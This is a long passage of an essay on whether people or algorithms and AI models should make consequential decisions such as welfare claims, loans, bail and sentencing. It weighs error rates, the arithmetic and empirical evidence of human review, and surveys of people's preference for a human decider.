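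People also use "bias" in ways that do not involve error rates. Kleinberg and colleagues reported that a program could reduce both crime and racial disparities, which can be measured by who ends up in jail. Another test for bias is to change one irrelevant fact and see whether the decision changes. By that test, GPT-4o was less biased than the judges in the war crimes appeal, provided that sympathy for a defendant is irrelevant. A program could give identical answers when only the defendant's race changes and still have very unequal false positive rates across races.

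### Whether humans and machines belong on one scale

Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, criticize arguments that machines would be an improvement because humans decide badly. They argue that machines decide in a fundamentally different way, rather than like humans with the bias removed. In their view, machines rely too much on what can be quantified, and bias often persists in them. Machines are also not ready to handle the emotional and moral considerations involved in decisions about people, and some of the human traits that cause trouble have virtues too.

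Humans and AI decide differently, but that alone does not prevent a comparison of their results. A thermometer works differently from a parent's hand on a child's forehead, but it is easy to test which detects fevers better. The same is true of diagnosing patients, approving loans, and determining whether a claimant's income is below the legal limit. Huq needs only this kind of comparison for the high-volume decisions he had in mind.

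The complaint about quantification, like Susienka's complaint about statistics, is more convincing against a bail program with a short list of inputs than against a language model that can read Daniel's whole file. But a model that reads a letter from his sister may still not give it the right weight.

Solove and Matsumi are more convincing about decisions with moral content. If compassion is sometimes part of a correct decision, an error rate that ignores it makes humans look worse than they are. But humans might not do better than AI even if the comparison included compassion, since judges who respond to a sympathetic defendant may also be harsh toward an unsympathetic one who deserves no worse.

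Their point about different ways of deciding also matters for checkable decisions, because two systems with the same error rate can make mistakes about different people. A program may repeatedly get it wrong for people like Catherine Taylor, whose details match someone else's, while tired officials may make mistakes about almost anyone. The two systems can be compared on one scale, but a government choosing between them also needs to know who is affected by each system's errors.

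### What would settle the question

For decisions that depend on checkable facts, such as most welfare claims, a government could find out fairly cheaply whether officials or a program decide more accurately. It could draw a random sample of claims that officials and the program had each decided, including both grants and refusals, and have investigators establish the facts without knowing who had decided what. The investigation of MiDAS covered only claims that the system had flagged, so it showed that most of the accusations were false but not how much fraud the system had missed.

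Testing decisions about loans and jobs requires an experiment, because lenders and employers see results only for the people they accept. Elena's bank could approve a small random share of the applicants it would normally refuse and see how many repay. It would lose some money on defaults but learn how many good borrowers its program and its loan officers each turn away. Employers could do something similar, as long as they measured the work itself and not only what managers thought of it.

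For bail, a court could randomly assign some defendants to the program and others to judges, then compare the results at the same jailing rate. People would still have to agree beforehand on how to weigh a missed hearing against a violent crime or a month in jail. In medicine, the Boston study will show how well the system performs with real patients, but comparing its assessments with doctors' will not show whether patients recover. Finding that out would require a trial that followed patients through treatment and included specialists among the doctors.

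AI needs to be tested on technical questions of law using real disputes in which each side is trying to win. Posner thinks AI may become established in private arbitration before it reaches the courts, and the American Arbitration Association already has an AI-driven platform. If arbitrators kept good records and let outside lawyers review a sample of decisions without knowing whether a human or an AI had made them, their cases could provide better evidence than any simulated appeal.

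No such study could show that Daniel deserves nine years. Researchers could test whether a machine gives similar sentences to similar offenders and ignores their addresses, and a machine that did both would have a real advantage over many courts. But a machine that added three years to every sentence would pass those tests too. People would first have to decide how severely to punish armed robbery, and their disagreements about that have little to do with who makes fewer errors. Posner said that in close cases, where the law could support either side, he would "want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it". A study of accuracy could not prove him wrong, because he is not claiming that the human is more likely to be right.

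## Evidence on whether adding a human improves decisions

People who ask for a human decision usually get a human who reviews what a machine has already decided. Elena's bank may automate her refusal if it gives her an employee to call. According to *The right to human decision*, the African Union, Canada, China and the European Union are among the bodies that have endorsed human review of important AI decisions, and together these bodies govern most of the world's population. A reviewer can correct the machine's mistakes but can also add new ones, so comparing the accuracy of machines and people working alone does not show whether review helps.

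### The arithmetic of review

Suppose a welfare agency's program refuses 1,000 applicants, and 100 of the refusals are wrong. Officials then review all 1,000. They correct 60 of the wrong refusals, but they also reverse 10 percent of the 900 correct ones and so pay 90 people who don't qualify. That leaves 40 wrongful refusals and 90 wrongful grants, so the review has increased the number of errors from 100 to 130.

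The officials would break even if they reversed 60 of the 900 right refusals, or about 6.7 percent. More generally, let *e* be the share of refusals that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong refusals that reviewers correct, and *f* the share of right refusals that they reverse. Review reduces the number of errors only if:

*f* < *c* × *e*/(1 − *e*)

The limit on *f* gets stricter as the program improves. For reviewers who correct 60 percent of wrong refusals, it falls as follows:

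| Share of refusals that are wrong | Break-even rate of reversing right refusals |
|---|---|
| 20% | 15% |
| 10% | 6.7% |
| 5% | 3.2% |
| 1% | 0.6% |

Reviewers who were useful when the agency bought its first program could therefore do harm ten years later, even if they were still just as good at their jobs. Huq warns of this harm in Psyche when he says that individual appeals can raise the net error rate.

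But the count gives every error equal weight. If a wrongful refusal does three times as much harm as a wrongful grant, the program's 100 errors have a weight of 300. After review, the 40 wrongful refusals and 90 wrongful grants have a weight of 210 (40 × 3 + 90), so review is worthwhile even though it adds 30 errors. At that weighting, the officials could reverse up to 20 percent of the correct refusals before review did more harm than good.

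The effect of review also depends on who asks for it. Suppose 80 of the 100 wrongly refused applicants appeal, but only 180 of the 900 others do. The same officials would correct 48 errors and add 18, leaving 70 errors. This pattern is plausible because applicants often know whether the agency has their facts wrong. Huq worries that money and confidence may determine who appeals instead. If 30 percent of each group appealed, the officials would correct 18 errors and add 27, raising the total to 109.

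### Experiments on people with AI advice

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence on how well people correct machines. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone, and the two together. On average, the combinations did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

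The results depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the combination beat both. When the AI did, adding a person made the results 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI's alone. One group of researchers found both patterns using the same experimental design. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 percent of the time, people 55 percent, and the two together 69 percent. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI was right 73 percent of the time, people 81 percent, and the two together 90 percent.

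Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the machine. If so, reviewers become less useful as machines overtake them, because they can no longer tell which outputs are wrong. But the experiments do not show what happens in an appeal. In over 95 percent of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Elena, by contrast, is contesting a single refusal and can bring facts the program never had.

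Newer experiments show the same loss with a more accurate AI. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), participants judged whether people were lying, with help from a model that was right 90 percent of the time. Participants were right only 76 percent of the time, even though the researchers gave them information about the model's accuracy and confidence. They wrongly rejected some of its confident accusations. A reluctance to accuse would do more harm in an airport security line than in a benefits office, where a false accusation of fraud can be worse than an undetected fraud.

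What reviewers see may matter more than how much they know about the model. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people fact-checked statements that an AI assistant was not very confident about. When the assistant showed them evidence without its verdict, their accuracy rose from 71.3 to 79.3 percent on the statements the AI had judged correctly, and it did not fall on those the AI had misjudged. Forms of help that led people to over-rely on the AI helped more when it was right but did more harm when it was wrong, so they did not improve accuracy overall. Elena's bank could likewise give its employee her repayment records without the program's score. The employee would still know that the program had refused her, unless the bank mixed in some files that the program had approved.

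### Judges who override an algorithm

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 bail cases before 62 judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. An algorithm recommended releasing or jailing each defendant. The judges overrode 12 percent of its release recommendations and 54 percent of its jail recommendations.

A judge may override the algorithm because she wants to release more people, which is not in itself a mistake. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, measuring how many released defendants missed court or were arrested again. Like Kleinberg and colleagues in New York, they used the near-random assignment of cases to judges to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released. On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by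 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent. About 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70 percent would have done better by choosing at random whom to override.

The other 10 percent did better than the algorithm alone. They had similar politics to their colleagues and about as much experience, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they said they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the less accurate judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime.

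A court would find it hard to act on this by leaving discretion to the best judges, because the estimates for individual judges are mostly too imprecise to identify them. The judges also had little chance to learn anything from the defendants, since they generally decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes. The study is therefore good evidence against letting officials override an algorithm based on written reports, but weaker evidence against an appeal in which an official listens to the person affected.

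*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and Huang, 2024) reports a randomized trial in another court, where a judge saw a risk tool's recommendations in some cases and not in others. The recommendations did not make the judge's decisions about cash bail more accurate. Replacing the judge with the tool, or with a language model of the time, would have made the decisions less accurate. Local officials had built the algorithm in the mid-Atlantic study and tested it on local defendants, so a city can't assume that its own algorithm resembles that one.

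Parole officers in Georgia may also have improved on an algorithm. It scored parolees from 1 to 10 and recommended a level of supervision, which officers could change. In *Striking a Balance*, Assamidanov and Powell (2023) examined 8,352 parolees with scores near a cutoff between levels. Officers chose stricter supervision than recommended for 1,254 of them and lighter supervision for 941. Within three years, police rearrested 55 percent of the first group, compared with 62 percent of those for whom officers followed the algorithm. Using the random assignment of officers, they conclude that the stricter overrides reduced reoffending and that the lighter ones had no significant effect.

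This shows that the officers' choices had good results, but not necessarily that they chose the right people. Closer supervision might have reduced reoffending just as much among parolees chosen at random. The overrides to lighter supervision are more interesting because they apparently saved staff time without a detectable increase in crime.

The evidence on judges is still thin. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, cites an assessment that found a serious risk of bias in more than half of the studies it covered. Reviewers who rarely use a machine's advice can be as much of a problem as those who always follow it. The paper reports that judges often override AI recommendations, and that in one laboratory study participants changed their predictions in only 7 percent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice.

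### What reviewers can add

Human review is most likely to improve decisions when the reviewer has knowledge that the model lacks. Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019), in *Strange Loops*, describe a medical model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. Such patients had done well in its training data, but only because doctors had given them much better care. A hospital that relied on the model alone might have sent some of its most vulnerable patients home. Even a doctor who was no better than the model at predicting most patients' outcomes would see the mistake at once.

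Gross errors of this kind are good targets for review because a reviewer can correct them without touching ordinary cases. Suppose the welfare officials reversed a refusal only when they found a plain factual mistake, such as another person's criminal record in the file. They might correct only 20 of the 100 wrong refusals, but if they reversed only 5 of the 900 right ones, errors would fall from 100 to 85, compared with the rise to 130 when officials corrected 60 wrong refusals.

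An applicant can also supply facts that neither the program nor the official had. Elena knows she has paid her old debt, and an employee who checks her receipt doesn't have to be better than the program at judging credit risk. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026), the main test of human oversight is whether the person affected can understand, question and reshape the decision, rather than whether the official exercises good judgment. Most of the experiments on oversight do not test whether the person affected can do these things.

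Finally, complaints can expose a fault that affects many people. If twenty borrowers show in one month that they have paid debts the bank's program still counts against them, the bank has probably stopped updating its records. Correcting the data would also help customers who never complained. A count of reversed decisions doesn't include this benefit, which arises only if somebody collects the complaints and looks for a pattern.

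To find out whether its reviewers help, an agency should have investigators recheck a random sample of the reversed cases. The reversal rate alone is not enough. The officials in the first example reversed 150 of 1,000 refusals and left 130 errors. Other officials might also reverse 150, but correct 95 wrong refusals and overturn 55 right ones, which would leave 60 errors. If all errors count equally, review does more good than harm when more than half of the reversals are right. If a wrongful refusal counts three times as much as a wrongful approval, more than a quarter is enough.

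The agency could recheck a sample of the refusals that reviewers upheld to estimate how many mistakes they missed. It could also give reviewers unmarked test files whose correct answers it already knows. These checks would help it interpret a very low reversal rate, which could mean that the program is accurate or that reviewers are not reading the files.

### Deference and blame

People defer to machines partly because they assume the machine is right. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) cites a study in which London police officers, who were supposed to check matches from live facial recognition, judged them to be correct at three times the true rate. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment in which human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations.

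Officials may also defer to algorithms because it protects them. Alex Albright studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not in others. Recommendations of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that the judges' decisions changed even when the algorithm's predictions did not, so the judges were not simply learning more about the defendants. This is likely because a judge who releases a defendant on an algorithm's advice can share the blame if the defendant commits another crime.

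The same motive can make judges harsher. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing a competitive election became much more likely to follow advice to jail high-risk defendants just before the vote, then went back to normal afterward. Misconduct hardly changed, so the public pressure that made judges follow the algorithm more closely did not make them use it better.

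Blame can also fall on people who had little control. In one of Green's examples, Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators. The chief called their work sloppy and said that the department had disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. The detective should have checked the match, but senior officials had chosen to give detectives a system that, by the chief's own account, was wrong 96 percent of the time.

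*Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* (Clyde, 2021) describes a similar arrangement in social media companies. Software chooses which posts human moderators see, and the company tells them which boxes to check and presses them to work faster. Clyde adds that a company with enough staff to review every decision properly would not need the software. This is true when people review every decision, but a bank that reviews only contested refusals needs far fewer people than one that decides every application by hand.

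### Green's alternative

Governments have written human oversight into their rules without much evidence that it works. Green surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machine, 14 emphasized officials' discretion to depart from an algorithm, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement.

The last group generally expected reviewers to have the power to disagree with the system, to understand it and to avoid relying on it too much. Green argues that none of this reliably helps. Officials with the power to override algorithms often use it badly. In several American jurisdictions, judges have overridden recommendations to release defendants, and have treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Explanations can lead people to trust a system even when it is wrong, and training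 reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. Green also thinks the task is unreasonable, since governments adopt algorithms because they predict better than officials, then ask the same officials to find the algorithms' mistakes.

Green concludes that human oversight gives the public a false sense of security and makes it easier for agencies to adopt bad systems. In *Loomis*, for example, the Wisconsin court was reassured that the risk score had not changed the sentence. Green points out that a score is useful only if it changes some decisions, and then it has to be good enough to rely on.

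Green would replace this with a two-stage review before an agency adopts an algorithm. First, the agency would have to justify in writing the use of any algorithm for the decision. Some uses would be prohibited however accurate the algorithm was. For the rest, the agency would consider how much individual discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm could make most decisions that need little discretion. If the agency wanted people to work with the algorithm, it would have to show by experiment that this improved decisions, first with laypeople and then with the officials who would use it.

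In the second stage, the public or an elected body would have to approve the plan. Green's model for local government is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, under which city departments need the council's permission to use surveillance technology. Requiring approval would put responsibility on the people who choose the system, and would have given Detroit's residents a say before the arrest.

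The proposal deals well with bad systems but less well with individual mistakes. A council hearing could not reveal that a program will misread Elena's file three years later, so she would still need someone to contact. Green also makes officials the default when evidence about how they perform with an algorithm is lacking. If the officials make more mistakes than the algorithm, that default also harms people, and an agency should have to justify it with the same kind of evidence.

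### When a human only seems to decide

Most research on oversight asks what the human contributes. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues ask what happens when people are mistaken about whether there is a human at all. They count a human as involved only if that person has some meaningful influence over the particular case, and they distinguish four situations:

| | A human has real influence | No human has real influence |
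|---|---|---|
| **A human seems to be involved** | Manifest humanity | Skeuomorphic humanity |
| **No human seems to be involved** | Faux automation | Full automation |

A skeuomorph is a design that imitates an older object, such as an electric candle with plastic drips of wax. The bank would be using skeuomorphic humanity if it sent Elena's refusal in a friendly letter signed by a loan officer who had never seen her application. Faux automation is the reverse, as when a delivery robot seems to steer itself but a remote worker is driving it. Companies have reasons to do both, because customers may dislike dealing with a machine and investors may like the promise of full automation before the technology is ready.

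Either mismatch makes a decision harder to contest. On the phone, Elena might appeal to the loan officer's sense of fairness when she should be asking which data the program used. With faux automation, she might look for a software fault when an employee had misjudged her. Both mismatches also mislead voters, who cannot decide whether they accept automated lending if they don't know which banks use it.

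On this account, an employee who approves every output is an example of skeuomorphic humanity, even though she is a real person with the formal power to disagree. Her review doesn't change the program's error rate, so on the accuracy view it does no harm beyond its cost and the false reassurance it gives. For Susienka and Tasioulas it is worthless, because they want someone to take responsibility for the decision, and the employee hasn't made a decision.

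Their claims do not depend on whether reviewers reduce errors. If Daniel is owed a judge who takes responsibility for his nine-year sentence, he is owed one even if judges who overrule the machine usually make the decision worse. But the judge must be free to disagree with the machine and have enough time to reach a different decision.

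## Whether people want a human decider when the machine errs less

If Daniel is owed a judge who takes responsibility for his sentence, we would expect people in his position to care about having one. But when people say they prefer a human decider, it is hard to know why. Someone who asks for a loan officer may want to deal with a person, or may expect a program to make more mistakes. The most useful studies therefore tell people how accurate the machine is, or ask them directly about dignity.

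### Choosing between a human and an algorithm

Bambauer and Risch (2022), in *Worse Than Human?*, asked 3,971 Americans whether a human or an algorithm should make a decision about them. Each person read about a decision on a coffee shop gift card, a traffic fine, a bank loan or a place in a clinical trial. The researchers randomly assigned each person a human or an algorithm, described the error rate of both as high, low or unknown, and let the person switch. In some versions the algorithm was also faster or offered better terms, such as a fine of $200 instead of $300.

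When the error rates were unknown and everything else was equal, 65 percent chose the human. When both error rates were low, 60 percent still chose the human, and 64 percent did when both were high, so the preference did not come only from guessing that humans are more accurate. But it was easy to outweigh. With the error rates still unknown, 65 percent chose the algorithm if it was faster or cheaper. When one decider had a high error rate and the other a low one, at least 74 percent chose the more accurate one.

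Of the people the survey first assigned to a human decider, 28 percent kept the human even when the human's error rate was high and the algorithm's was low. Price and speed can't explain this, because the algorithm was never more expensive or slower. Some of them may have kept the human only because they started with one, since people throughout the survey tended to keep their first decider.

Some people also gave up accuracy for money. When the human had the low error rate and the algorithm had the high one, 17 percent chose the algorithm if both offered equal terms, and 34 percent chose it if it offered better terms. So the survey doesn't show that people value accuracy above all else.

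Because the survey used the words "high" and "low" instead of numbers, it can't show how many extra errors people would accept to have a human decide. It also relied on paid online workers, who may be unusually comfortable with software. Even so, when the survey software rejected some of them for failing an attention check, more than twenty wrote to ask the researchers to overrule it. Bambauer and Risch left out criminal sentencing because its consequences are much graver. In a pilot study, however, they found that the number of people who wanted a human did not differ significantly between a criminal charge and a traffic offense.

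### Fairness when both judges are accurate

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) reports two experiments, with 1,710 and 5,086 Americans, about a man who loses his case before either a human or an algorithm. In the first experiment, he wanted a refund for a camera, bail, or a lighter sentence for manslaughter. The second used only the bail case. The researchers described both kinds of decider as highly accurate. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the algorithm's procedure 0.47 points less fair than the human's in the first experiment and 0.58 points less fair in the second.

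A hearing raised the fairness rating by about 0.3 points, and so did a decision whose reasoning people could follow. Each raised the algorithm's rating about as much as the human's. In the second experiment, participants rated an algorithm with both features no less fair than a human with neither. This supports the view that people mainly want reasons and a hearing, whether a human or an algorithm decides.

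Participants also doubted that the algorithm was as accurate as the human. Chen and colleagues attribute about 29 percent of the gap in the second experiment to beliefs about accuracy and 27 percent to beliefs about thoroughness. They attribute only 12 percent to whether the decider understood John's perspective and 2 percent to whether John could voice his arguments. They conclude that the gap could close or reverse where algorithms can be shown to perform better.

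Their own figures support a more cautious conclusion. They estimate that the gap would shrink from about 0.59 points to 0.42 if people thought the two deciders equally accurate. The estimate depends on assumptions that the experiment couldn't test, but it gives little reason to think that accuracy alone would close the gap. *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy* (Mok, Nanda and Anderson, 2023) found a similar gap when people saw identical loan assessments attributed to either a model or a human analyst.

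### Feeling like an object

*'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) gave an early statement of the objection that automated decisions are degrading. The researchers asked people about algorithms that refused a loan or a promotion, raised a car insurance premium, moved a passenger off an overbooked flight, or froze a bank account. Participants' concerns included indignity, arbitrariness and being judged by generalizations. But every decision went against the person, and the study compared styles of explanation rather than human and machine deciders. Participants might have made some of the same complaints about a human who refused the same loan.

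Formosa, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Medical AI and human dignity*, made that comparison. They asked 478 North Americans to imagine being patients, and varied whether a health professional or an AI app decided and whether the outcome was good or bad. Some of the decisions were diagnoses, of skin cancer for example, and others concerned who would get a kidney or a ventilator. Participants then rated how far the decider had treated them as less than human, on a scale from 1 to 5:

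| Decision | Human decider | AI decider |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis made | 2.50 | 3.17 |
| No diagnosis | 2.78 | 3.26 |
| Kidney or ventilator given | 2.62 | 3.31 |
| Kidney or ventilator refused | 3.01 | 3.52 |

An AI that gave the patient a kidney or ventilator thus scored worse than a human who refused one. But when participants rated whether they had been treated respectfully, that AI scored higher than the human, 3.37 to 3.06. People may find a machine impersonal without feeling insulted by it, at least when it gives them what they need. For diagnoses, however, feelings of respect depended more on who decided than on the outcome.

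The example scenario in the paper gives no error rate, so some participants may have disliked the AI because they expected it to be wrong. Two other studies suggest that expected error is only part of the explanation. *Who should decide how limited healthcare resources are prioritized?* (Rolison, Gooding and colleagues, 2024) found that people thought computer programs were better able than staff to decide without bias or error, but saw the staff as having agency and emotion. In *Should AI allocate livers for transplant?*, 82 percent of respondents expected AI to be less biased than humans, but only 69 percent found it acceptable for allocating livers. At least one in eight respondents expected less bias from AI but did not find its use acceptable.

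*Ethical use of artificial intelligence to prevent sudden cardiac death* reports interviews in which patients gave a reason similar to Susienka's. They regarded AI as objective but thought it could not bear the moral responsibility that medical decisions involve. Some also said they would forgive a doctor's mistake more readily than a machine's.

### Whether the preference has shifted

Machines have improved a great deal since most of these studies, but newer research gives no sign that the preference has disappeared. *Community perspectives on health AI* reported in February 2026 that participants in public discussions still wanted patients and health professionals to make the decisions. Some said AI was not yet reliable enough, a reason that could soon be out of date. Others feared losing trust and human connection, which greater accuracy would not restore.

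Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, asked 7,651 people about sentencing, bail and arbitration, and again treated the lower perceived fairness of machine judges as the problem to solve. They added a human judge who consults an algorithm but has the final say. According to NJB's seminar notice of the same title, this judge's review was sometimes thorough and sometimes brief. Overall, adding the judge eliminated the fairness gap even when the review was minimal. The gap closed completely among white and conservative participants, but only partly among Black liberals.

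These newer studies don't show whether the preference has weakened, because that would require asking the same questions of similar people over several years. Participants in the court experiments also judged the machine from a description. Someone who has argued a case with a capable language model and found that it understood the argument might answer differently.

### Offenders who prefer a human judge

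The psychologist Mandeep Dhami reports that criminal offenders she has worked with prefer a human judge to an algorithm, even when they know the human might make more mistakes. Tasioulas takes the remark from Hannah Fry's 2018 book *Hello World*. It includes neither the number of offenders nor an error rate, so it is much weaker evidence than the experiments, but it concerns people who have faced punishment.

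Dhami disagrees with the offenders and would rather be sentenced by the algorithm than by a fallible human being. Tasioulas thinks the offenders have noticed that a judge who can answer for a decision treats them as rational agents, and he considers this important. He leaves open how much accuracy we should give up for it.

The offenders may also have chosen the judge for a simpler reason, since a guilty man doesn't necessarily want an accurate sentence. If Daniel deserves nine years, a judge who errs may give him seven, and he may hope that "the human touch" will work in his favor. To rule this out, researchers could tell offenders that the judge and the algorithm give the same sentences on average, and that the judge's mistakes are as likely to add years as to remove them. If most offenders still chose the judge, the hope of leniency wouldn't fully explain their choice.

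### Preferences as evidence of a real value

Even then, the offenders could still be wrong. Many gentlemen once thought it dishonorable to take an insult to court instead of fighting a duel, and few people now believe that this feeling revealed a real value. To support Tasioulas, the offenders' preference should depend on what he thinks is valuable. If so, they should lose interest in a judge who does not take responsibility for the decision.

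The 2026 experiments by Chen and colleagues count against his view, because most participants were satisfied with a judge who barely reviewed the algorithm's recommendation. He could reply that the judge still had the final say, so participants may have assumed that she took responsibility. Researchers could test this better by telling participants that she had never departed from a recommendation. If their fairness ratings then fell to the level of the algorithm alone, people would seem to prefer a human decider because a human can answer for the decision. If the ratings stayed high, people would seem to want only the appearance of a human decision.

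The stakes should matter too, since Susienka claims a right to a human decision only in some high-stakes cases. In the first experiment in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, the fairness gap was about 0.35 points for the camera refund, 0.41 for bail and 0.56 for sentencing. Her view predicts this order, but the differences between the three gaps were small enough to be due to chance. A larger experiment that confirmed these differences would support her view. If it found the same gap for camera refunds and prison sentences, that would suggest a general dislike of machines.

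### Felt disrespect as a harm

Preferences might matter even if they reveal no deeper value. If a correct decision by a machine leaves Elena feeling humiliated, that is bad for her, and a bank or court has some reason to avoid it. Such feelings may also have wider effects. Paul Formosa said in Hospital + Healthcare's *AI in health* (2022) that patients who feel dehumanized may struggle to accept AI recommendations however accurate they are. Courts face a similar problem, because people are more likely to obey the law when they think its procedures are fair.

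But most people would object to being tricked into feeling better about a decision, so they must care about more than feelings. Elena's bank could try such a trick by having an employee sign every refusal without reading it, and the 2026 results suggest that this might work. Chen and colleagues warn that token oversight can make a bad system seem legitimate, a danger they call "human-washing". The paper on the 2022 experiments also warns of elaborate hearings that never change a machine's decision.

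People also differ in what humiliates them. Formosa suggests that some patients may prefer AI for conditions that carry a stigma, such as mental illness or diseases caused by smoking. Some feelings of disrespect deserve little weight, such as those of a patient who feels degraded because his doctor is of another race. A dislike of machines deserves more because it is not a prejudice against anyone, but it still has to be weighed against the harm that extra errors do to other people.

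How much weight this argument deserves depends on how strong and lasting the harm is, and imagined cases are a poor guide to that. Researchers could interview people some weeks after a machine or an official had refused them, and compare those who had received the same outcome and explanation. If the people refused by a machine were more distressed, the argument would be much stronger. If the two groups felt much the same, most of the harm would come from the refusal itself.

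### A habit that may pass

The preference may also come from familiarity, as Huq suspects. Bambauer and Risch's survey randomly assigned people to start with an algorithm or a human; 62 percent of those who started with the algorithm kept it, and 58 percent of those who started with the human kept the human. If a first assignment can influence people within minutes, a lifetime of dealing with human officials probably does too. Bambauer and Risch also point out that the share of American adults who thought online dating was a good way to meet people rose from 44 percent in 2005 to 59 percent in 2013.

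Learning about an algorithm has a similar effect. In a survey across several countries, *On preferring people to algorithms* found that strong majorities preferred a human. Briefly describing the data behind the algorithm reduced the majority by 11 percentage points, while briefly describing the human's expertise increased it by only three. People who had had good experiences with algorithms tended to prefer them, but those experiences may not have caused the preference, since people who already liked algorithms may have used them more or judged them more kindly.

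If the preference does fade, people may still have lost something valuable. Philosophers such as Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum have described adaptive preferences, in which people who are deprived of something learn to stop wanting it. Bambauer and Risch doubt that this explains their results, because people currently meet a mix of human and automated decisions, and it isn't clear which they would be adapting to. Their reply is reasonable for now, but it would no longer be convincing if nearly every bank and welfare office stopped offering a human decider.

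It therefore matters how the preference fades. Suppose a court let defendants choose between a judge and a more accurate machine for ten years, with equal waiting times and the same right to a hearing. If fewer and fewer chose the judge, and even people whom the machine had sentenced chose it again, the wish for a human would look like a habit. If many kept choosing the judge after they had tried both and seen the error rates, familiarity with judges would no longer explain their choice. But if people stopped asking for a judge only after the court had removed the option, they might still want one and have given up asking.

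## Which decisions should stay human, and at what cost in errors

A court that let defendants choose a judge over a more accurate machine would accept some avoidable mistakes. The number depends on how often the judge and the machine each err and how many cases go to the judge.

Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions a year. If its officials err in 12 percent of cases and a machine errs in 8 percent, the officials would make 1,200 mistakes and the machine 800. Keeping the officials would therefore result in 400 extra errors, or one for every 25 decisions. If the machine's error rate fell to 2 percent, keeping the officials would result in 1,000 extra errors, or one for every ten decisions. For simplicity, the example counts all errors as equally bad and ignores human review.

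### Four ways to weigh the cost

People who value both accuracy and human deciders could combine the two in at least four ways:

| View of the right | Extra errors if the machine errs in 8% | Extra errors if the machine errs in 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 400 (humans decide) | 1,000 (humans decide) |
| Pro tanto, worth up to 5 extra errors per 100 decisions | 400 (humans decide) | 0 (machine decides) |
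| Lapses once machines are better | 0 (machine decides) | 0 (machine decides) |
| Each person chooses, and 30% choose a human | 120 | 300 |

Someone could hold that the right is absolute in a few domains, such as criminal sentencing, and accept whatever errors follow. Le Moli comes closest to this view in *AI vs Human Dignity: When Human Underperformance is Legally Required* (2022). Le Moli argues that international law treats dignity as the source of other human rights, so dignity can require a human to act however well an AI would perform.

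Le Moli's examples show that dignity limits how institutions may use technology, but not that a human has to make any particular decision. They include cameras in changing rooms, employers who demand health data, and online benefit systems that shut out people who struggle with computers. She also mentions torture, which international law forbids whatever its benefits. But a state can respect that ban simply by not torturing anyone. If it insists on less accurate human judges, it will imprison some people whom a machine would have cleared, which also injures their dignity.

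A better practical argument for an absolute rule is that it removes an incentive to exaggerate the gains from AI. If the right gives way when those gains are large enough, an agency that needs to save money has a reason to overstate them.

On the pro tanto view, someone has to set a limit on how many extra errors to accept in order to have a human decide. The table assumes a limit of five per 100 decisions, so the officials would lose their role once the machine's error rate fell below 7 percent. High stakes do not clearly raise or lower that limit, because they make it more important that a person takes responsibility for the decision but also make each mistake worse.

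The number of extra errors from keeping decisions human is also limited, because even a perfect machine could prevent only the mistakes that humans make. For these officials, the limit is 12 per 100 decisions. For anyone willing to accept that many, no improvement in machines could outweigh the right to a human decision, even though the right is not absolute in principle. Training the officials better would lower the limit.

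The third view suits people who want a human only to prevent mistakes. It implies that the officials should already have stopped deciding when the machine's error rate reached 11.9 percent, even though keeping them would then have meant only ten more errors in 10,000 decisions. Susienka and Tasioulas could not accept this, because such a small gain would hardly cancel what they think a judge owes a defendant. The view also depends on reliable measurements, and the agency would need to keep some trained officials in case the machine got worse.

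Letting each person choose leads to fewer errors than an absolute right to a human decision, because most people in the example leave the decision to the machine. But as the machine improves, the cases decided by humans account for a growing share of the errors. When the machine's error rate is 2 percent, those cases are 30 percent of the total but account for 360 of the 500 errors. These figures assume that people who choose a human have typical cases, which may not be true.

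### Who bears the extra errors

If the 10,000 decisions are diagnoses, nearly all of the 300 extra errors affect the patients who asked for a doctor. Adults may already refuse lifesaving treatment, so it would be odd to forbid them from accepting a 12 percent chance of a misdiagnosis instead of 2 percent. The argument is weaker for parents choosing for a child, or for a patient with an infectious disease.

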